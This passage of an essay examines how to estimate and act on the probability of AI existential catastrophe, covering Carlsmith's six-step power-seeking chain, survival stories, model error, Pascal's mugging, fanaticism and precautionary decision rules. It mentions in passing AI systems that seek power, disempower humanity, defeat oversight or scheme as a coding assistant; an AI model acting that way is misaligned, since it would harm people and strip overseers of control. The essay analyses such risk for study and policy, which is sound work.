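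This justifies some discount, but it is hard to say how large. Reassuring arguments are also filtered, since AI companies have money at stake and employees who become frightened may leave. A critic who dismisses every argument for danger as a product of the community it came from can no longer learn from any of them. Checking predictions against events is more useful here than further debate, because the results don't depend on who argues better.

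### Long chains

The argument about AI has many steps, and a chain of steps can be weak even when each one looks strong. Suppose a disaster needs six things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26%

If each of an argument's six steps has a 50% chance of holding, the whole argument has a 1.6% chance. Someone who finds every step plausible can easily end up much more confident in the conclusion than that.

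The best-known chain is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It has roughly six steps: (1) by 2070, people can build powerful, goal-directed AI; (2) they have strong incentives to do so; (3) safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive; (4) some unsafe systems get the chance to do great damage; (5) the damage grows until humanity has lost power for good; and (6) this loss is an existential catastrophe. According to Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Carlsmith's probabilities for these steps multiplied to about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to about 10%.

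People often get such calculations wrong by treating the steps as unrelated. If each of six steps has a 50% chance on its own, but each later step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six happening is 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 30%. Treating the steps as unrelated would give 1.6%. Some steps in the argument about AI are probably related in this way. If AI systems become far more capable than people, they will be harder both to make safe and to stop.

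Dividthe argument into more steps can also lower the total. Someone who splits each of the six steps in two and gives every half a cautious-sounding 80% lowers the total from 26% to 7% without learning anything about AI. Each half should have been given about 89%, which would have left the total unchanged. But many people feel rash giving any step more than 90%, and with that limit the total for twenty steps can't exceed about 12%. By the same method, one could conclude that a commuter probably won't get to work, because the alarm has to ring, the bus has to come, the driver has to be sober, and so on.

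A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Ten independent routes with a 1.6% chance each would add up to about 15%. Routes to an AI catastrophe aren't independent, because nearly all of them require very capable AI, so the total for ten such routes would be lower, but still higher than the figure for any one of them. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* uses a model that includes disasters in which people never lose control of AI, and finds the chance of existential catastrophe comparable whether or not they lose control.

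Richard Chappell tries to avoid the problem by keeping his argument short. His "ultra-minimal" case in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* begins with the premise that superintelligence is just a matter of time, since nothing in principle prevents it and we shouldn't assume that society will stop it. This is easier to follow than a six-step argument, but being shorter doesn't make it more likely to be true. The premise contains several claims about science, money and politics, each of which a sceptic can question.

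### Counting the ways to survive

In a chain like Carlsmith's, survival is what happens if any step fails. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask instead what would have to go right. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful; humanity bans the research; powerful systems have goals that lead them to leave us alone; or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If these are the only ways, doom requires all four to fail:

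P(doom) = P(no barrier) × P(no ban, given no barrier) × P(bad goals, given neither) × P(oversight fails, given all of that)

If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of failing, the total risk is 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues think an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these safeguards to rule out any significant risk. That depends on what counts as significant. To get the risk below 1%, each safeguard needs about a 68% chance of working even after the earlier ones have failed, which is more demanding than it sounds. Oversight, for example, would have to succeed against systems that are already extremely powerful and hostile. Cappelen and colleagues are also considering the next few thousand years, so their total isn't comparable with Carlsmith's, which stops at 2070.

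Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how easily the 6.25% moves. The best methods of overseeing powerful AI will probably use AI, and those methods will fail if people can't make AI trustworthy in the first place. If half the chance of successful oversight comes from such methods, then once alignment has failed, the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%. The risk of doom becomes

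0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 9.4%

which is half as much again. The safeguards can also interfere with one another. Grossi imagines that a frightened world cuts funding for AI research, but somebody builds a powerful system anyway, and by then the methods of control are out of date.

Allowing for safeguards that nobody has thought of lowers the estimate further. One with a 50% chance of working cuts the 6.25% to about 3.1%, and four cut it to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there may be no sensible figure or range. He is right that these sums can't produce a precise answer, but the 0.39% depends on four extra safeguards, each with an even chance of working after everything else has failed. Inventing safeguards is a poor way to find reassurance, as was inventing possible motives for the aliens.

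In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung suggests using both methods together. A chain like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound on the risk because it can miss routes to disaster, while a list of survival stories gives an upper bound because it can miss ways to survive. Dung's example of a neglected way to survive is a world with many superhuman systems, some or all of them hostile, where the others would stop any one system from taking over. If the lower bound were above the upper bound, at least one of them would have to be wrong.

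In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare their estimate to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. If you list the usual reasons for not coming, such as illness or a better party, it would be odd for the friend to stay away for a reason you had missed. But people know the usual reasons because they have been to a lot of parties. Nobody has watched a civilisation deal with superintelligent AI, so it would be less surprising to have missed something. Dung's bounds also depend on the probabilities given to each step in the chain, and if these are all too high, the result can overstate the risk even if it leaves out every other route to disaster.

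*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that the structure of these scenarios is still as contested as the numbers. This limits what multiplying probabilities can achieve. It can show people whether their own beliefs are consistent and which step they and someone else disagree about, but it can't give them better beliefs about the steps.

### When every step is uncertain

Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumes AGI has already arrived. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe, close to the 23.2% that respondents gave when asked directly. Yet Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, and *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

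An exaggerated example shows how the same answers can produce such different figures. Suppose an argument has six steps, each either almost certain (99%) or almost impossible (1%), and we have no idea which. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives a mean risk of 1.6%. In one of the 64 possible combinations, all six steps are almost certain and the risk is about 94%. In the median combination, three steps are almost impossible and the risk is about one in a million. The median is so much lower than the mean because a single low step is enough to make the whole chain unlikely.

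The mean is the better guide to how worried to be. If people lived on 64 planets, one for each of those worlds, and didn't know which planet they were on, about one planet would be lost. Each person should therefore give their own planet a 1.6% chance of being lost, however safe most of the planets are. Being unsure about the steps doesn't lower this mean if the uncertainties are independent, and it raises the mean if they are positively correlated. For example, if the six steps are equally likely to be all almost certain or all almost impossible, the mean risk is about 47%.

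Bates's 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds, which a few high-risk worlds raise much less than they raise the ordinary mean. It describes a fairly typical world and doesn't show that people who worked with 18.7% were too worried. Bates didn't think the risk was negligible either, and said a 1.6% chance of dying would be a reason to think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger. The essay's advice to funders is sensible whichever average one prefers. If most of the danger lies in a few of the worlds we might be in, it is worth spending a lot to find out whether we are in one of them, for example by working out how hard alignment is.

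### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations assume that the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what to do when it might not be. Write X for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the argument is sound". The argument is either sound or it isn't, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

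P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

An expert's report supplies only P(X given A). Suppose a report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a hundred thousand, or 10⁻⁵. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁵ × 0.001 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

The risk is about eleven times what the report says, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

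A one-in-a-thousand chance that a scientific argument is flawed is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A safety analysis for a particle collider took about 30 steps to reach a risk of less than two in a billion a year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the analysis.

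An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists didn't yet know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right physics but left one reaction out of their model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

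Doubts about theory, model and calculation apply to alarming arguments as well. Suppose someone argues that AI has a 50% chance of destroying humanity. A listener gives the general theory of how AI systems behave a two-in-three chance of being adequate, its application to future systems one in two, and the detailed reasoning nine in ten. The chance that the whole argument is sound is then 2/3 × 1/2 × 9/10, or 30%. If the listener would put the risk at 1% without the argument,

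P(X) = 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 15.7%

This is much less than 50%, but it isn't a dismissal of the risk. The result also depends on the 1%, which has to come from outside the formula. A listener who thinks other arguments would still support a 20% estimate of the risk if this one failed gets 29% instead.

The formula raises the estimate most for people who say the risk is practically zero, just as one pessimistic model supplied most of the total in Chappell's weighted average. If their argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and a 5% risk if it is, the overall estimate rises to about 0.5%. To keep the estimate near one in a million, they need an argument that is almost certainly sound, or a good reason to think the risk would be tiny even if the argument failed.

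*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues that people have no basis for refusing to assign probabilities below 1%. The chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. Outcomes in large, complicated systems often have probabilities very near 0 or 1 too. The coin figures are correct for fair coins, but if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone has swapped in double-headed coins, the chance of 20 heads is about one in a thousand. We can be confident in tiny probabilities for coins because we know a great deal about them.

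People who fear AI can abuse this reasoning. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) says that a philosophical objection to the case for danger lowers the probability "but not all the way down to zero", so there is still a risk. In that sense, almost any imaginable event is a risk, however absurd. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, on the blog Reflective Altruism, objects to people who assign a 1% chance to a strange claim and then rely on the enormous stakes to justify acting on it. The possibility of error rules out absolute certainty, but any particular number above zero, including 1%, still needs an argument.

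Separate arguments for the same conclusion reduce the chance of being misled, provided they don't share a mistake. Engineers use this idea when they argue that a system is safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes Assurance 2.0, a method for working out how confident to be in each part of an argument and carrying that confidence up to the conclusion. The method can also combine different arguments to rely on fewer assumptions. The paper applies it to the case for extinction in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Deep uncertainty makes that case much harder to handle than one about a scheming coding assistant at a company, where people can list the ways things might go wrong. Ord and colleagues also recommend setting up a team of devil's advocates to attack each risk assessment, which would help with the shortage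 of people who are paid to disagree.

### Shrinking large claims

Anyone who asks for money or effort to prevent a catastrophe is also making a claim about how much good it will do. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had often heard people argue that charities working against extinction must be the best to support, because saving humanity is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" is enough. He replied in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

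He starts with a website that ranks beers. If it ranked them by average score, a beer with three perfect reviews would beat one with hundreds of nearly perfect ones. The site therefore treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the overall average of 3.66 stars, which keeps beers with few reviews near that average. Three five-star reviews then give a beer a rating of about 3.97, while a hundred give it 4.88.

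Karnofsky treats good deeds in the same way. Suppose experience tells us that the value of our actions is normally distributed (the familiar bell curve) around 0 with a spread, or standard deviation, of 1. Somebody now estimates that a certain action is worth 1,000, and the errors in such estimates have a spread of 10. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the adjustment for GiveWell. It is an average of the two figures, with each weighted by one over the square of its spread. Experience gets a weight of 1/1² = 1 and the estimate gets 1/10² = 0.01, so the adjusted value is

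(1 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000) / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 10

When an estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself, a bigger claim counts for less. For an estimate of X with an error spread of X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Under a flat discount, a bigger claim still counts for more. Someone who gives a wild claim a 99.99% chance of being worthless still values it at 0.0001 × X, so a stranger who wants their money can overcome the discount by naming a bigger X.

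The adjustment applies to the value of an action, so it can't show that a catastrophe is unlikely. Someone could accept a 10% risk of extinction and still use Karnofsky's reasoning to doubt that a particular charity would reduce it. Karnofsky also thought people could rarely do the calculation properly, because they would have to choose a prior, the range of values they would expect from experience before seeing the estimate. He preferred to state his intuitions openly and let others argue with them.

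The choice of prior makes a large difference. A reader, David Barry, showed this with an estimate that a health programme saves a life for $100, which he assumed was in the top 5% for cost-effectiveness. The typical cost per life is about $4,500 if most charities of that type are spread over a ten-thousandfold range, but about $260 if most are spread over a tenfold range.

The shape of the prior matters even more. On a bell curve with a spread of 1, an action worth 1,000 is practically impossible, so the calculation treats nearly all of the estimate as error. Neither source of information makes the answer of 10 plausible, since it lies ten spreads above what experience would lead us to expect and 99 error spreads below the estimate. In the comments under the post, Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates but denied that a bell curve was the right prior for such extreme cases.

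The alternative is a heavy-tailed prior, under which very large values are rare but not practically impossible. Suppose one action in ten is worth more than 10, one in a hundred more than 100, and one in a thousand more than 1,000. An estimate of 1,000 with an error spread of 10 then hardly shrinks. With an error spread of 1,000 it falls to about 9, a severe cut but still thousands of times more than the bell curve leaves. The bell curve may seem natural to someone thinking of everyday good deeds, but probably not to someone thinking of the campaign that wiped out smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people.

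## Acting on a tiny or unknown probability

People usually have to leave some chance that a large claim is true, however much they discount it. If the stakes are big enough, a tiny chance can produce an enormous expected value, and they must then decide whether to act on it.

### Pascal's mugging

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a robber who stops the mathematician Blaise Pascal in a dark alley. The robber has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the robber will use magic powers to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers, and would use them to keep any promise he made, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The robber promises 1,000 quadrillion days, or 10¹⁸, so the expected gain is

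10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics and gives him the wallet.

Most people would say that Pascal should have kept his money. But paying has the higher expected value, because the probability that the robber keeps his promise is multiplied by the size of the reward, and the robber can promise a reward of any size. If Pascal had put the chance at 10⁻³⁰, the robber could have promised 10³² days. Pascal's argument for believing in God relied on an infinite reward, and people often reject it because arithmetic with infinity gives strange results. The robber's promise is finite, so that objection doesn't apply.

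Pascal had a better answer earlier in the conversation. He gave the robber one chance in a thousand of repaying ten times the money, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times as much, since few robbers have 20,000 livres. If Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the robber gains nothing by promising more. Holden Karnofsky's adjustment for charities has the same effect when the prior is a bell curve. Pascal lost his wallet because he then agreed to one fixed probability for every promise. He could also have asked why he should expect a reward for paying rather than a punishment. Another magician might hate people who give in to robbers, and with probabilities this small, Pascal has no good way to tell whether reward or punishment is more likely.

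These replies don't cover every case. Under a heavy-tailed prior, credence may fall too slowly to offset the growth in the promised payoff. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version without magic, in which the mugger asks a stranger in a pub for a pint and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the very small chance that an everyday act will affect it.

### The devil's tickets

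In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how someone could end up in Pascal's position through a series of sensible choices. You are dying, and you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. You accept. He then offers a hundred years, with the chance of success again cut by a thousandth, and you accept again. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night. Stopping after ten swaps would have given you a 99% chance of ten billion years.

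Each swap looks like a good deal, yet nobody would prefer the last ticket to the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, it is better to give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something sufficiently better. On a timid theory, there are sometimes tiny drops in probability that no increase in the prize can make up for. On a theory that is neither reckless nor timid, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

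Timidity has odd results, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. In a new version, a winning ticket saves 10,000 people 99% of the time, and 999 the other 1%, when the machinery partly fails. That is clearly an improvement. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if the machinery fails, which is better still. After a thousand such changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people, and a failure saves nobody. A timid theory may still deny that this is better than the original raffle, even though every step was an improvement.

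In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) accepts the reckless answer, which he calls fanaticism, because he finds the alternatives worse. One alternative is to cap how much value the world can contain, so that the robber can't promise enough to outweigh a tiny probability. But if the world is already close to the cap, saving more people adds almost nothing. The value of giving to a malaria charity today could then depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, which would be strange.

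Fanaticism has similar trouble. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, discusses a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. One toss creates 2 happy lives, two tosses create 4, three create 8, and so on. The expected number of lives is infinite:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Every possible result of the game is finite, so a fanatic prefers an unplayed game to any result it could have. A fanatic who is given a slightly better version, which always creates one extra life, will pay $100 after seeing the result to swap it for a fresh play of the ordinary game. If they foresee this, they will pay $50 beforehand to prevent the swap, although they could have kept the better game for nothing by turning the swap down.

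Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuition against fanaticism without giving up some very plausible principle. Although this doesn't oblige Pascal to pay the mugger, it does make the absurd conclusions of expected value a weak reason to abandon it everywhere, since its rivals lead to absurd conclusions too.

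### Treating small probabilities as zero

People who want to ignore far-fetched disasters can set a threshold and treat any probability below it as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends doing this however large the stakes are. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the same idea in 1714. Regulators use such thresholds, for example when they disregard a chemical that adds less than one in a million to a person's risk of cancer.

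A threshold deals with the robber immediately, but its verdict depends on how people divide up the danger. Suppose a government ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000, and some catastrophe has a 1-in-20,000 chance of happening each year. Every year officials look at the risk, find that it is below the threshold and do nothing. Over a century the chance of catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%

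This is fifty times the threshold. The officials could consider the whole century at once, but they might then have to explain why they chose a century rather than a thousand years or one afternoon. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that no theory of this type can avoid the problem.

A probability can be divided among people as well as among years. If 10,000 researchers together would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each would lower it by about one in a million on average. If they all ignored probabilities below 1 in 100,000, each would dismiss their own contribution, although most people would consider the combined reduction very important. Similarly, if everyone in a country of 300 million people has a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, about 300 cancers would be expected.

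The possible outcomes of a single choice raise the same issue. In a lottery with a million tickets and a million different prizes, each prize has a one-in-a-million chance, so a person who ignored them all would think the ticket worthless. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that any procedure for deciding which small probabilities to keep will have problems. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a more careful version, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at the extreme ends, except to break ties. Under this version the ticket still has value, because most of the prizes lie in the middle, but the government still has no way to decide whether to look at a year or a century.

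The chance of dying on any one car journey is minute, yet wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* explains that small risks from many journeys add up to a substantial lifetime risk, which the habit reduces. It denies that this justifies any sacrifice at all for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large reward. This seems right, and it suggests that people should apply a probability threshold to the total effect of a lasting policy rather than to each occasion. A government that ignores a small yearly risk of extinction will ignore it every year, so it is fairer to assess the risk over a century.

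### Is AI a case of Pascal's mugging?

Many people who take the danger from AI seriously give it a probability between 1% and 10%. Even 1% is 100 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger. People insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that, and this isn't considered a case of Pascal's mugging. The stakes are also large without counting trillions of future people, since eight billion are alive now.

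Narayanan and Kapoor bring up Pascal in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They warn that if extinction is unimaginably bad because it prevents all future lives, preventing it becomes everyone's top priority all the time, however unlikely it is. This is a reasonable complaint about people who would still give it top priority at a probability of one in a quadrillion. But Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that a genuine 1% risk to billions of people would have drastic implications for policy, even without counting future lives. Their separate objection is to the 1% estimate itself.

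Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity therefore can't use Pascal's mugging to justify ignoring the risk. Only someone who thinks the probability is tiny can do that, and they also have to explain how they can be so sure when their own reasoning might be mistaken.

The excuse might be more plausible from a single donor. Even if the catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, a £100 donation may have less than one chance in a billion of preventing it. Someone who distrusts tiny probabilities could reasonably prefer to buy mosquito nets. But this argument is about one person's small contribution. A government, a large foundation or an AI company can affect the risk much more, and the example of the 10,000 researchers shows what happens if everybody reasons like the donor.

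### The break-even probability

With AI, the usual difficulty is that people can't agree on a probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. If estimates of the danger from AI are no better than that, comparing costs and benefits may seem pointless.

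Often, though, a decision needs much less than an exact probability. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, c the cost of a precaution and r the share of the expected loss that the precaution removes. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pL. Taking the precaution has an expected loss of c + (1 − r)pL, since people pay the cost and still face the remaining danger. The precaution is worth taking if

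c + (1 − r)pL < pL

which rearranges to

p > c / (rL)

Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of value, and a precaution that uses up 5 units would halve the expected loss. The precaution breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 5 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 1%. Someone who puts the probability at 3% and someone who puts it at 60% should both support the precaution, because the decision depends only on whether the probability is above 1%.

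Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for situations where we know only that a probability falls within some range. His example is a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits lie. The same reasoning can count against a precaution. If a new technology costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake.

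In an argument about AI, r may be harder to estimate than p. If the precaution removes only 5% of the expected loss, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. If it removes none, the precaution isn't worth taking even against a near-certain catastrophe. So two people who both put the probability of catastrophe at 5% can reasonably disagree about a law because one of them expects companies to evade it or move abroad. Someone who does nothing about AI because they expect precautions to fail isn't denying that the danger exists.

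The rule also becomes fanatical again if L is large enough, because following it would then mean taking almost any precaution that had the slightest chance of working. Someone who counts future generations might raise L from 1,000 units to 1,000,000, which would lower the break-even probability to 0.001%. The rule is most convincing when the break-even probability is well above the level at which people's estimates become meaningless, as 1% arguably is.

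Sunstein points out that some ranges are too wide for the method. If a technology might cost anything from nothing to $900 billion, and its benefits might fall anywhere in the same range, regulators can't decide what to do by comparing the ranges. They may then want a rule that doesn't use probabilities.

### Three rules and one table

A table can show the gains and losses from the same precaution. Assume for now that it works by limiting the damage, so that a catastrophe causes a loss of 500 units instead of 1,000, plus the 5 units spent on the precaution.

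| | AI is harmless | AI is dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carry on | 0 | −1,000 |
| Take the precaution | −5 | −505 |

Expected value recommends the precaution if the chance that AI is dangerous is above 1%, as before.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 for carrying on and −505 for the precaution, so someone following maximin would take the precaution, even if the chance of the danger were one in a trillion.

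Minimax regret compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances. If AI turns out to be harmless, the precaution has wasted 5 units. If AI turns out to be dangerous, someone who carried on is 495 units worse off than if they had taken the precaution. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, so it also favours the precaution.

Rules that ignore probability lead to bad choices in Pascal's mugging. Someone who follows minimax regret would hand over the wallet, since the most they could regret by paying is the loss of one happy day, while by refusing they might miss out on 10¹⁸. Someone who follows maximin would keep the wallet, because the worst outcome of paying is that the mugger breaks the promise. But if the mugger threatened to take away happy days instead of promising them, that person would pay too.

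The precaution might also cause a catastrophe of its own. A pause by the most careful AI companies might let a reckless one take the lead, or an authority with the power to control all advanced computing might become a permanent dictatorship. This adds a third possibility to the table, in which carrying on would have been fine (0) but the precaution leads to disaster (−1,000). Each option can now end at −1,000, so the two tie under maximin. Under minimax regret, the better choice switches to carrying on, because the precaution can now leave people 1,000 units worse off than necessary, compared with 495 for carrying on.

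It says so even if the precaution is very unlikely to backfire. Expected value at least makes people compare the two dangers. If q is the chance that the precaution leads to disaster, it is worth taking when

p > 1% + 1.99q

If the precaution had a 1% chance of backfiring, the danger from AI would have to be about 3% to justify it. A one-in-a-million chance of backfiring would barely raise the break-even point above what it would be with no such risk.

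Maximin also does badly with precautions that make a catastrophe less likely but no less severe, as most measures against extinction would. If such a precaution fails, people lose 1,000 units to the catastrophe and another 5 to the precaution, for a total of −1,005. Without the precaution, they can lose at most 1,000. Although maximin is known for extreme caution, taken literally it can therefore rule out every precaution that isn't certain to work, even one that would halve a 50% chance of extinction.

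### When the worst case should decide

Defenders of maximin have usually limited it to special circumstances. Sunstein describes three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for using it: people can't assign reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the rule secures, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three held to a high degree.

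The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a limited form of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. He illustrated maximin with a choice between two options. One gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, you should obviously choose the second option, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner's principle recommends avoiding the worst case when all of Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic.

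For AI, the condition about gains causes the most disagreement. Extinction is unacceptable, and nobody has a reliable probability for it. But many people care a lot about what AI might bring, such as cures for diseases that are killing them now. A permanent ban would give all that up, so it fits Gardiner's principle badly. A delay of a few years would give up much less, although the loss isn't small for someone who will die in the meantime.

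According to Hopster, scholars who disagree about much else in the precautionary principle all seem to accept that a threat must be realistic, not a far-fetched fantasy, to justify precautions. This requirement excludes Pascal's robber, but it also makes the principle depend on probability again. Calling a threat realistic means roughly judging that it isn't too unlikely, so the principle has its own probability threshold, though not a numerical one. People who think AI takeover is science fiction and people who think it is likely could both accept Gardiner's principle without resolving their disagreement.

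Sunstein thinks maximin is generally a bad rule for regulators. His earlier article *Maximin* lists four situations in which it can be attractive: the worst case is very bad and fairly likely; it is very unlikely but so bad that expected value still favours preventing it; nobody can assign probabilities; or extreme outcomes are more common than usual. In the first two, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would give the same answer, and maximin makes a difference mainly when probabilities are missing. Even then, Sunstein warns against using it if removing the worst case would be very costly, would create new dangers or would rule out a "miracle", an improbable but enormous benefit. Miracles raise the same problem as Pascal's mugging, so someone who won't act on a small chance of extinction shouldn't rely on an equally small chance that AI will abolish death.

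A more moderate approach gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this is a better basis for precaution than ignorance of the probabilities, and that it makes sense even when people know them exactly. In the table, someone who treats a small chance of the worse outcome as about twice its real size would take the precaution if the danger were above 0.5% rather than 1%. Many people seem to feel this way about extinction, and the approach doesn't require them to guard against everything.

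Legal Planet's *Cost benefit analysis and deep uncertainty* (2022) proposes guidance under which government agencies would consider several techniques for such cases, including α-maxmin, which gives a weight α to the worst outcome of each option and the remaining weight to the best. Carrying on then scores −1,000α and the precaution scores −5 − 500α, so the precaution scores higher if α is above 1%, the same figure as the break-even probability. An official who can't say whether the probability of the danger is above 1% now has to decide whether the worst case deserves more than 1% of the weight, which is hardly easier.

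Some critics doubt that any one rule can describe sensible caution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues, in reply to Gardiner, that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions better than his principle does. A captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout and steer well clear of the rocks. It would be odd to ask which of these is the strongest version of the precautionary principle. A government worried about AI could likewise require tests, train inspectors and prepare for emergencies without first agreeing on a rule for all uncertain threats.

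### Policies that work in many futures

Planners who face deep uncertainty often look for a policy that does tolerably well across many possible futures. In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, analysts use computer models to test several plans in a large number of futures. They look for the conditions under which each plan fails, improve it and test it again. They prefer a plan that is good enough in a wide range of futures to one that is best in the future they consider most likely.

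In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad asked whether this preference, known as robust satisficing, implicitly relies on the probabilities it is meant to do without. A plan that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 futures sounds impressive only because we assume that those 900 aren't all very unlikely. Adding more futures in which the plan works would raise its score, just as listing more kinds of survival makes extinction look improbable. Mogensen and Thorstad also asked why planners should accept a plan that is merely good enough, when they could look for the best plan and count robustness as one of its merits. They considered several possible answers from decision theory and voting theory, and used them to work out which version of the rule is most defensible.

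The method is still useful for finding weaknesses. A plan for AI that depends on companies reporting their own accidents will fail if the companies have strong reasons to hide them. People can learn this without knowing how likely such a future is, and they could then add independent inspections. But the method can't always determine how much to spend on preparing for futures that some people consider absurd.

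The policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour have a c of zero or less in the break-even rule once we count their side benefits. Better computer security, for example, may pay for itself by stopping ordinary criminals, in which case governments should want it at any value of p. These policies are the easiest to defend to the public, and governments should adopt them first.

Side benefits can help even if they don't cover the whole cost of a precaution. If a precaution costs 5 units and brings 4 units of other benefits, its net cost is 1 unit, and the break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.2%. Someone who put the probability of the danger at 0.5% and someone who put it at 20% could then both support the precaution, though someone who put it at one in a million would still object. This is a less demanding version of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose, and it would let governments do more.

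### Research and open options

If a decision depends on which side of 1% the danger lies, finding out can be worth a lot. Take someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is either 0.1% or 3% and considers the two equally likely. The average is 1.55%, so they should take the precaution, and their expected loss is

5 + 0.5 × 0.0155 × 1,000 = 12.75

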